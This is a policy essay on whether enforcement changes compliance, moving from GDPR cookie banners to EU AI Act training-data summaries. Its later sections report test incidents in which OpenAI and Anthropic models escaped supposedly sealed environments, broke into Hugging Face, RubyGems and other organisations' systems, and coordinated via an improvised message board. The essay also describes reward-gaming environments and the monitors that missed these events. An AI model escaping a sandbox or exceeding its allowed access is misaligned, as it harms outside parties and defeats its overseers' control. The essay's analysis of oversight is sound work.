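Researchers can use cookie banners to check whether websites fixed a manipulative design before regulators specifically punished it. These banners ask visitors to accept tracking, and for years many had a large "accept" button but no equally simple way to refuse. On 31 December 2021, the CNIL ruled against Google and Meta for this.

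*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) uses web archives to reconstruct the banners on 11,364 websites in 30 countries between 2018 and 2024. Among sites that had a banner throughout, the share with a reject button rose from 2.9 to 30.7 percent. The increase was slow at first, even though the CNIL had fined Google in January 2019 for obtaining invalid consent. It sped up in 2022, after the ruling about reject buttons, and again in 2024.

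The timing in France is the most informative. After the ruling against Google and Meta, Dimova and colleagues found 16 percent more French sites complying by March 2022 and another 22 percent by September. They saw no similar jump after the CNIL published its cookie recommendations in January 2020, or after its March 2021 deadline for following them. Some of the sites that complied after March 2022 may have been waiting to see what Google did, since it announced its new banner that April.

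So most websites didn't infer from the first Google fine that their own banners were unfair. More of them changed after a regulator punished that exact design, but about 69 percent of the sites still had no reject button in September 2024. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) is more optimistic, reporting that most websites quickly drop a design once a ruling declares it unlawful. Even if that is right, the response is narrower than the one Johnson found in American workplaces, where employers near a publicised offender also improved on standards the offender hadn't broken.

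Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret:

| Country | Banners with a reject button, September 2024 | Cookie cases | Total fines in those cases | First national guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 61% | 15 | none listed | 2020 |
| Spain | 43% | 74 | €37.0 million | 2019 |
| Slovakia | 43% | none listed | none listed | none listed |
| France | 42% | 43 | €645.3 million | 2020 |
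| Poland | 20% | 2 | €40,000 | none listed |
| Lithuania | 14% | none listed | none listed | none listed |

Across 23 countries, compliance correlated at 0.42 with the number of cases and at 0.62 with whether the regulator had published guidelines. Guidelines seem to matter more, although in France they achieved little until the CNIL backed them with a fine. Countries that publish guidelines may simply have more active regulators. Slovakia did well with no recorded cases, which Dimova and colleagues attribute to spillover from abroad, but Slovenia also had none and reached only 18 percent compliance.

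One of the paper's authors works at the CNIL, and the findings reflect well on the CNIL's ruling. The method also captured only 53 percent of the banners that people found in a check of 500 sites. This should affect the trend less than the level.

The companies that supply ready-made banners did little to spread the change. Dimova and colleagues expected them to respond to the ruling by improving their customers' banners, but those customers' websites improved at a similar pace to websites with their own banners. Complaints from a privacy group did help. In May 2021 noyb challenged 500 websites that used banners from one large supplier, OneTrust, and 42 percent had fixed some of the problems by August. Each website had received a complaint about its own banner, so the case clearly applied to it.

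Adding the button was also not enough to make the choice fair. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) followed one supplier that added a "reject all" button in August 2022. Visitors chose it about 20 percent of the time. In December the supplier added an "X" that closed the banner and counted as a refusal, and the refusal rate rose above 70 percent. A website with the first design had the button that regulators wanted, but most visitors who would have refused with an easier option were still accepting. This is close to box-ticking, though a website owner may not have known how much the "X" mattered. Dimova and colleagues add that manipulation is still common, and so are sites that ignore the visitor's choice.

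A smaller study, *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025), supports the same conclusion about what enforcement can change. It tracked 2,400 websites for nine months and found changes in two features that anyone can see on the page. After enforcement events, the share of sites with a visible "reject all" option rose by 9.3 percentage points, and the share with pre-ticked boxes fell by 4.8 points.

### Tracking behind the banner

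Trackers are software that records what people do online, often across many websites. Most visitors never see them, so they are a better test of hidden behaviour than the banners are. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019. After the GDPR, the average number of trackers rose from 16.6 to 22.8 on EU sites and from 9.3 to 19.4 on sites outside the EU. If EU sites had added as many trackers as the others, they would have averaged about 26.7. The actual average was 3.9 lower, a reduction of 15 percent.

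The reduction included about two trackers per site that collected and shared personal information, so it wasn't only cosmetic. But advertising trackers, which earn websites money, didn't fall significantly, and neither did the number of trackers on news sites. The estimated effect of the GDPR was also smaller, at about one tracker per site, when the sample was 29,735 sites instead of 294. Sites outside the EU started with far fewer trackers, so some of their faster growth may have been catching up, although the researchers' checks of earlier trends found no sign of this.

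These figures measure the effect of the whole law rather than of a fine. Miller (2025), in *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?*, adds that the number of trackers fell after Google's 50-million-euro fine and then rebounded. Website owners may have first feared that they would be fined next and then noticed that hardly anyone else was fined. The effect of a fine at the paper mills was also much weaker in the second year.

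One finding supports starting enforcement with visible failures. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports that, among globally popular websites, those without a cookie banner had more trackers on average than those with one. A website that skips this visible requirement may therefore also be worse in ways that are harder to see. If the same is true of AI developers, a missing safety report could help a regulator decide where to look first, but it would not help the regulator distinguish between the developers that did file one.

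### Recent fines and the limits of the comparison

British enforcement picked up again in 2025. The ICO issued six GDPR fines worth more than £20 million, up from two in 2024, according to Slaughter and May. The largest was £14 million for the outsourcing company Capita. The ICO also fined the software company Advanced £3.07 million, about half of what it had first proposed, over a ransomware attack that disrupted health services. Mondaq's *Fine of nearly £1m by ICO against South Staffordshire* describes a later case against a water company after hackers published the data of more than 633,000 people.

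The ICO openly aims for the reminder effect. When it fined the law firm DPP £60,000, its interim director of enforcement said it was publicising the firm's errors to highlight the need for all organisations to keep checking their security (ICO's *Law firm fined £60,000 following cyber attack* (2025)). The ICO also criticised DPP for not reporting the breach on time. The contrast with the leniency towards Knuddels fits the principle of treating concealment more harshly than honest reporting.

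Law firms help to spread the lessons of enforcement to other companies. BCLP's *Cyber Security Trends* (2020) turned ICO decisions into security tips while the British Airways and Marriott cases were still undecided. Kerr-Shaw, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Recent ICO Data Breach Enforcement Emphasizes the Importance of a Robust Breach Response*, advised clients to compare their security with official guidance and update their plans for handling breaches. They also suggested considering legal privilege for internal security documents, which can keep those documents from a regulator. The same fine can thus lead a company both to improve its security and to make its problems harder to see. Similarly, Heyes's polluters invested in being difficult to inspect.

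The GDPR's lessons apply unevenly to AI developers. The law covers thousands of firms with similar banners, policies and password systems, so many of them can learn exactly what to change from a ruling on one. There are few leading AI developers and their testing procedures differ, so they would learn less from a ruling on one of their peers. But a change at one large developer affects many people, and *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) notes that multinational companies often apply EU data protections worldwide.

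Having many regulators also had benefits that a single AI Office can't reproduce. France could punish a design that other countries tolerated, and researchers could compare places with strong and weak enforcement. A mistake by the AI Office would affect every provider of general-purpose models in the EU, with no neighbouring regulator to show what a different choice would have done.

The biggest difference from AI development is how much outsiders can see. Researchers could count reject buttons on websites without the owners' permission, and noyb could find hundreds of offenders remotely. Even so, most of the websites that Dimova and colleagues followed still had no reject button more than two years after a regulator punished that design. The pressure on an AI developer is even weaker when the failure is in its internal tests, which outsiders can't see.

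## The first AI Act letters to companies that had not answered

The AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the content it used to train the model. Outsiders can check whether a company has done this, much as they can count the reject buttons on websites. Some of the AI Office's first letters went to companies that had not published a summary. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab had started collecting and grading the summaries months earlier. Their records are the closest thing so far to a before-and-after measurement of how enforcement affects AI developers.

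### The letters of 24 August

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in dealings with the Office, had found it very cooperative until then. He reads the letters as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

One set of questions, about safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. The other, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal enquiries about copyright.

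Only the companies that ignored the enquiries are clearly non-responders. A company that talks to the Office every week but never completed the form could have received the same letter. The Commission hasn't revealed how many companies fell into each group or named any of them. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The number of companies is also uncertain, because The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* gives "more than 30" as the total for all the letters, not just those about copyright.

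The law obliges companies to answer, but ignoring the first letter doesn't yet lead to a fine. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one too risks a fine. The August letters are therefore near the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, roughly level with the notices that regulators sent to American paper mills, which had no detectable effect. The Office doesn't appear to have fined anyone under these rules so far. On 2 December, the Dublin researchers' website still described the Office as investigating.

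### A form that large developers ignored for a year

The AI Office published the form, a six-page template, in July 2025. Developers use it to report who made the model and what kinds of data went into it, such as public datasets, licensed material, crawled websites, users' conversations and text written by other AI models. They also report how they respected copyright holders' wishes and removed illegal content. The template is mandatory even for developers that give their models away, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

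Large developers mostly did nothing during the year when the duty to publish a summary of their training data already applied but the Office couldn't yet enforce it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by two advocates of open data, describes what OpenAI, Google and Mistral published with the large models they released between August and early December 2025. Each company provided a short passage saying that the data came from the internet, licensed sources, users and so on. All three had explicitly accepted the duty to publish a proper summary by signing the Code of Practice.

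Open Future suggests that the companies were playing a game of chicken, in which each waited for another to publish the first full report. This resembles the contingent compliance that Bowles described. A shopkeeper who obeys price controls while others cheat loses some profit, but the first developer to list the websites it copied also makes that list available to copyright lawyers. Going first could therefore be much more expensive than complying later.

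In March 2026 only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). One of the four was Microsoft, whose summary was for a small model called Phi. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that Microsoft's was the only one of the five summaries then available to get a failing grade. They add that if small teams of researchers could fill in the form, well-funded laboratories should be able to as well.

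The Office tried persuasion in the meantime. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports an official's complaint that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the summary. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that the Commission was openly questioning whether leading firms complied. Neither the complaint nor the public questioning had much visible effect at first.

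The large developers began publishing summaries as the deadline approached. Shortly before it, Maynard's *EU AI Act Training Transparency* listed eleven models from seven providers, now including Google, Meta and OpenAI but still not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. A few days after the deadline, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) also included Anthropic and Mistral. The researchers found nothing published by any Chinese company except MiniMax.

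By 2 December the researchers had found 80 summaries, including the first from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. But the number of models without a summary had also grown, from 20 to 46. Of the models the researchers thought needed a summary, 66 percent had one in August and 63 percent had one in December.

These percentages are rough because there is no central register of summaries, as Maynard notes, and every count depends on how hard somebody searched. In August the researchers also planned to start counting closely related models separately, which alone would have lengthened the list of missing summaries. But neither list in December included any models from Alibaba or Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, so more than 46 summaries were probably missing.

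### How the researchers grade a summary

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Methodology* (2026) breaks the template into 242 small checks, because a count of published summaries can't show whether anybody could use them. One check is whether the developer gives its name, another whether the contact address is more specific than the company's general mailbox, and a third whether the document is easy to find. Each check has a weight from 1 to 25, depending on how much it matters to someone trying to use the document.

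A summary gets one score for transparency and one for usefulness. Transparency covers how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is. Usefulness covers whether the intended readers can find it and understand it. Each score is the percentage of available points that the summary earns,

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of check *i*, and *s*ᵢ runs from 0 if the summary fails the check to 1 if it passes. Suppose there were only two checks, with weights of 25 and 1. A summary that passed only the heavy one would score 96, which is an A+. A summary that passed only the light one would score 4, which is an F. In between, 80 earns a B+, 60 a C+, 50 a C, 40 a D+ and 25 a D.

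The researchers acknowledge that the weights are their own judgment, and another team might rank some developers differently. A more serious limitation is that they assume what a developer writes is true unless the summary contradicts itself. This is understandable, because they can't inspect the training data, but a detailed and false summary would get a better grade than a vague and honest one.

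The researchers' aims also matter, because they are campaigning for more transparency, with funding from Mozilla, and designed the checks to tell good-faith summaries from bad-faith ones. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the peer-reviewed paper behind the grades, suggests that low-quality summaries may break the law. The AI Office may be more lenient, especially as the law calls for summaries that are comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed.

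### Mediocre grades for cooperative companies

The table shows the grades on 2 December for the four large American developers, three Chinese companies that had published nothing in August, and four small or open developers.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models listed as missing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C (one C+) | D+ | 6 |
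| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Tencent | 1 | C+ | C | 0 |
| ByteDance | 4 | C | D+ (one D) | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ | 0 |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | A+ and B+ | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ | 0 |

None of the 19 graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached a B in any category. Tencent, which was silent in August, got the same grades as Google, and ByteDance's were nearly the same as Meta's and Anthropic's. The grades are a poor guide to which companies meet regulators regularly and which had ignored the form until the autumn.

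Signing the Code of Practice doesn't seem to have helped much either. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and its summaries are about as good as those of the companies that signed. Google, a signatory, is responsible for 14 of the 46 missing summaries, more than any other company. But Google covers whole families of models with a single document, so it may believe that some of those 14 models already have a summary.

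The grades reflect fairly concrete omissions. In August the AI Accountability Lab complained that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers wrote that they used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not which edition, so publishers can't check whether their pages were included. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date. Microsoft wrote that it "may" take a certain step to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page, away from the documents about its models.

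The researchers concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations, but the evidence doesn't require so harsh a conclusion. A developer facing a dozen copyright lawsuits has an obvious reason to write as little as its lawyers allow, and that may have nothing to do with how it treats safety. The small developers with good grades often publish their training data anyway, so they give up very little by filling in the form and may be no more conscientious than the large ones.

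Still, the pattern is close to what Ganglmair and colleagues found in German privacy policies, where firms supplied the facts an official could check off but didn't make the policies easier to read. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all score better on supplying information than on making it usable. OpenAI got the same two grades for every model from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's grades stayed the same from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Mythos 5.1, and only its transparency grade rose, by one step, with Claude Haiku 5.5. The grade bands are wide enough to hide small improvements, but each company seems to have worked out an acceptable version once and then reused it.

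Better grades wouldn't necessarily tell the public much about safety. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such mandates won't build accountability while the practices, standards and reasoning behind AI systems stay hidden. Even a perfect summary of a model's training data wouldn't show whether the engineers looked into a strange test result, or who decided that the model was good enough to release.

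### The deadline or the letters

The researchers' count of summaries rose from 5 to 39 between 12 January and 7 August, or about 1.1 a week, and from 39 to 80 between 7 August and 2 December, or about 2.5 a week. Several other things happened in those later months, so the faster pace cannot be attributed to the letters alone.

The letters went out 17 days after the August count. Companies that had just missed the deadline were probably finishing their summaries during that time and would have published them without the letters. Lawyers were also urging companies to comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), for instance, advised companies to make sure their summaries and other required documents were complete and up to date.

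Much of the increase also comes from one company, Microsoft, which published 12 of the 16 summaries still waiting for a grade in December. By 7 August the researchers had graded all but one of the summaries they had, so at least 11 of Microsoft's 12 must have turned up later. Without those 11, the pace after 7 August falls to about 1.8 a week. Some of them cover models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023 and don't need a summary until August 2027. Fear of a fine this year can't easily explain why Microsoft documented those models, and it more likely decided to document the whole family at once.

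New releases also raise the count. A developer that publishes a summary with every model will have more summaries in December than in August even if its behaviour hasn't changed, and GPT-6 Astra and several new Claude models were added to the list this way. The researchers can count only the summaries they find, and they wrote in August that they had found some by accident, so a few of the later ones may already have been on obscure web pages then. Their public grades, which the press covered, may also have embarrassed some companies into publishing even without action by the AI Office.

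DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance are the best evidence that the letters achieved something. On 7 August, after the deadline had passed, nobody could find a summary from any of them, but by December they had published six between them. They fit Virkkunen's description of the companies she wrote to, and some of the letters went to Asia. However, only the Commission and the companies know whether these three received one. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi also had no summary in August, and they were still missing from the December lists. If they received letters too, the letters worked on at most three of the seven companies.

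Even if a letter did prompt the three companies to publish, this would be specific deterrence at most, since nobody had punished them. A careful developer corresponds to a company that received no copyright letter and only read about the others. The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August the researchers publicly named it as lacking a summary, although OpenAI had published one for a sister model, GPT-5.6 Luna. On 2 December it was still on the missing list. OpenAI may have a good legal reason, because a model built on Luna might not need its own summary. But if news of the letters had led OpenAI to check its paperwork for gaps, it would very likely have found this one.

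Anthropic's record is similar. It has published summaries for its models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, and the six missing summaries are all for versions 4.1 to 4.6. The company seems to have adopted the form for new models without going back to complete it for older ones. The reminder effect should show up in this kind of backlog, but so far it hasn't.

The effect of the letters would be easier to judge if the AI Office published the names of the companies it wrote to. The template includes the date of the last update and links to earlier versions, so researchers could work out when many of the summaries first appeared and compare companies that received a letter with companies that had the same gap but did not. But equal publication rates in the two groups would be hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of each group published a summary by December. The letters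 might have had no effect, or they might have prompted both groups to publish equally, which would be strong general deterrence. Shimshack and Ward could detect the response of paper mills that had not been fined only because they had years of monthly records from before the fines. The AI Office's first year of enforcement has no such baseline, because hardly any companies were complying before it.

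The form also measures a narrow kind of openness, since a training-data summary has little to do with publishing safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, including ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent. The reviewers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine had results at or before launch, though the companies may have run tests in private. The review stops on 15 September, three weeks after the letters, so it can't show whether these companies have since become more open about safety as well.

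### Grok and the ban on sexual deepfakes

The AI Office's letters concerned a form that most people have never heard of, whereas the scandal over Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was a highly visible safety failure. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X, where people use Grok, after manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared there. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Office couldn't yet enforce the AI Act's rules for models.

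This case had some clear advantages over a letter about copyright as a signal to other developers. Every company that makes an image model knew about it, and the failure was obviously a serious moral one, so few could have thought the Commission was being petty. Other developers could also check whether their own models would undress a person in a photograph.

Its weakness is that the investigation was into X as a platform. A company that sells an image model but doesn't run a social network could decide that the case was about spreading the pictures and didn't apply to it. In Johnson's study, employers near a publicised offender likewise improved only if they were in the same sector.

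EU legislators then dealt with this problem more directly than any penalty on X could have. An amendment to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, adding protections against non-consensual sexual deepfakes, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). From 2 December, the Act bans AI systems that generate such material or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to every developer, whatever its managers thought about X. The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse affected well-run nuclear plants in roughly the same way, through new oversight more than through the fine on its operator.

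Researchers could test whether other developers tightened their safeguards in response to the investigation itself. They could send the same requests to every image model at regular intervals, using photographs of consenting adults, and see whether refusals became more common after January, after July or only after the ban took effect in December. Public outrage would make the result harder to interpret, since a company may fix its model because its customers are disgusted rather than because the Commission has opened an investigation.

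The training-data summaries provide a little evidence about xAI, the company at the centre of the scandal. In August, seven months after the investigation began, the AI Accountability Lab found that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, or any relevant measures, in the template's section on removing illegal content. xAI may have filtered its data without reporting it. But by December, its summary for Grok 4.5 had a C for both transparency and usefulness. Most of Anthropic's summaries had the same grade for transparency, and all of them had a lower grade for usefulness.

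## Safety failures at cooperative AI developers and how regulators responded

The most serious AI safety failures to become public in 2026 happened during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and none involved missing paperwork. Both companies had signed the Code of Practice, published safety procedures and stayed in contact with the AI Office. Nobody had yet paid a fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so these failures can't show whether fining another developer earlier would have prevented them. But the companies' own accounts describe in unusual detail the kind of problem that such a fine would have to prevent.

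### The July incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They found ways onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release.

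OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the access to a misunderstanding with a contractor that left a supposedly sealed test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the contractor had noticed the incidents, and neither had the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach.

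Other developers had similar problems. Meta later made a comparable admission, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### Warnings that went nowhere

In late May, an OpenAI team saw a model using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy activity by the models crashed an internal service. Security staff closed the holes they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI says the people leading this response did not know about the message board or what the messages between models implied. The company began stopping the tests on 19 July, about seven weeks after the team's first observation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before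 Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used the software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face.

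In the spring, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. For most of these, the company checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six of them, or one in 23,500. If it had checked a random 1 percent of the runs, it would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one break-in. Checking a random 10 percent would have raised that chance to about 47 percent, and a reviewer would still have had to recognise the break-in.

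Anthropic also found that it had kept using some training environments that reward cheating. Automated monitors flag such environments and a person then decides whether each flag is right, but reviewers dismissed some valid flags as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such flaws in its environments contributed to the July incidents, but it hasn't established this.

Both companies could have filed every document on time and still had these problems. Nothing in their accounts suggests that anyone decided to break a rule. The reviewers resemble Feldman's good people, who sincerely misjudge what they see, and a larger expected fine would probably not have changed their minds. But Anthropic knew by spring that it was building training environments faster than it could check them, and OpenAI had chosen which work to monitor. Those were decisions about staff and computing power, which a credible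 threat of enforcement could influence.

### A rival's announcement as a reminder

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found all three incidents by 24 July. This is the clearest known example of the reminder effect at an AI developer, but the reminder was a competitor's incident report, not a penalty. OpenAI had described a specific failure, so Anthropic knew to search for models that had reached the internet from a sealed environment. French websites responded similarly after a regulator ruled against a specific banner design.

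Fear of enforcement may have been part of the motive. The AI Office's powers were due to begin twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, and a company would look better if it discovered its own break-ins before its victims did. Neither company mentioned a regulator's case against anyone else when announcing its changes, though companies rarely volunteer that kind of motive.

The comparison with OpenAI may also have reassured Anthropic a little too much. In its first post, Anthropic listed several ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's and judged its own to be closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the model's values. A month later, it described them as both a failure of operational security and two failures of alignment, meaning that the models themselves had behaved badly. Anthropic had gathered more evidence by then, which may be the only reason its description changed.

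OpenAI's disclosure left out that its models had also misused RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, in May. RubyGems had to suspend new registrations for four days and remove more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). The public learned who was responsible only in September, from three outside researchers. OpenAI then confirmed its models' involvement and said they had been using the site to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

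The researchers report that OpenAI had not told RubyGems about the attack. If they are right, Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, either the company still couldn't find the attack in its own records or it knew and kept quiet. An early enforcement case against a rival might have encouraged OpenAI to search more thoroughly, but it could also have made the company more reluctant to report what it found.

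### What the companies changed

By late August OpenAI had paused part of its training, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with access to tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the training or testing unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI also wrote clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can approve a restart.

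Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment, ends the test and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to check that their environments are sealed and that each test can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. It also began tightening the rules for when reviewers can dismiss a flag.

These changes concern habits as well as equipment. The 30-minute rule, for instance, makes stopping the default when nobody is sure. But staff can start following a rule written in August less strictly by December, particularly if most alerts turn out to be false and a launch is close, and outsiders can't see how often they follow it.

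The outside investigation of OpenAI was also narrow. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators worked at OpenAI over six days. The period they studied excluded late May and June, when people at the company first saw the warnings. The investigators could learn a lot about how the models behaved, but much less about why nobody passed the warnings to the right people.

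### What the AI Office asked

In its letters of 24 August, the AI Office asked about copyright and about how some developers protect their models, let outsiders test them and monitor their use after release.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received these safety questions at that time. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a report that the letters went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the Office, and adds that the Commission wouldn't say whether these two had received one. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026), Commissioner Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Good relations may therefore have spared some careful developers the first formal questions.

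If so, the exemption didn't last. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Citing that report, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. One topic of the requests was whether the companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

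This sequence fits responsive regulation fairly well. The Office began with conversation and moved to formal requests when that didn't produce enough information, although neither company had refused to cooperate. Cornelißen notes that the Commission can fine a provider for a false, incomplete or misleading answer to such a request. At this stage, an otherwise careful developer that answers carelessly could face a fine sooner than one that doesn't reply, which risks a fine only after ignoring a second letter.

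In November, the Commission followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Of the Office's known questions, those about changed practices come closest to addressing safety culture, but the companies will write the answers themselves. An open letter summarised by Uuk urges the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, including their evaluation results.

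The Office also gets information from incident reports, but it is patchy. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI filed a report about an incident in which its models had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission's spokesman wouldn't say when the report arrived, and told journalists that "incident reports are not just a tick-box". OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident by September, although the Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

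### Whether the law covers testing

The legal basis for all of these questions may be weak, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. An unnamed Commission official replied in the same article that the Office won't enforce the law in the testing phase. But the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

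More broadly, the Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce risk from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is a product law, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. Applying its powers to unreleased models therefore raises difficult questions of interpretation. The main model in the Hugging Face incident is an especially awkward case because OpenAI never intended to sell it.

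On the narrower view, the AI Office could act only after a test had gone badly wrong. It might have no power to act on what OpenAI observed in late May, when the July break-in was still preventable. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. A law that covers only successful escapes would give the Office few of the near-miss reports that aviation regulators rely on.

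The available remedies also work better on individual models than on the companies that build them. Harshvardhan Pandit, one of the Dublin researchers who grade training-data summaries, points out that a company ordered to restrict a model can reply that it has shut that model down and now uses another. The same teams, with the same habits, would build the replacement. Pandit suggests checking whether companies keep the promises they made in the Code of Practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident.

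### Checking for a healthy risk culture

One of those promises, Measure 8.3 of the Code, requires developers of the most advanced models to promote a healthy risk culture, so that the people responsible for serious risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way. Measure 8.1 covers who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, and Measure 8.2 covers the staff, money, information and computing power those people get. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets all three measures but concentrates on 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

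A regulator can check the first two measures mostly from documents. But an organisation chart wouldn't have helped much at OpenAI, because the company had people responsible for security and they didn't hear the news from May.

The Code suggests some signs of a healthy culture. Leaders explain the safety framework to their staff, and people use the internal channels for reporting concerns. In anonymous surveys, staff say they are comfortable raising problems. The company doesn't retaliate against workers who take concerns about serious risks to the authorities.

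Surveys can miss gradual drift, as in aviation, so the Office could learn more by tracing individual warnings through a company. It could ask when someone first noticed each known problem, when a person with the power to stop the work heard about it, and what caused any delay.

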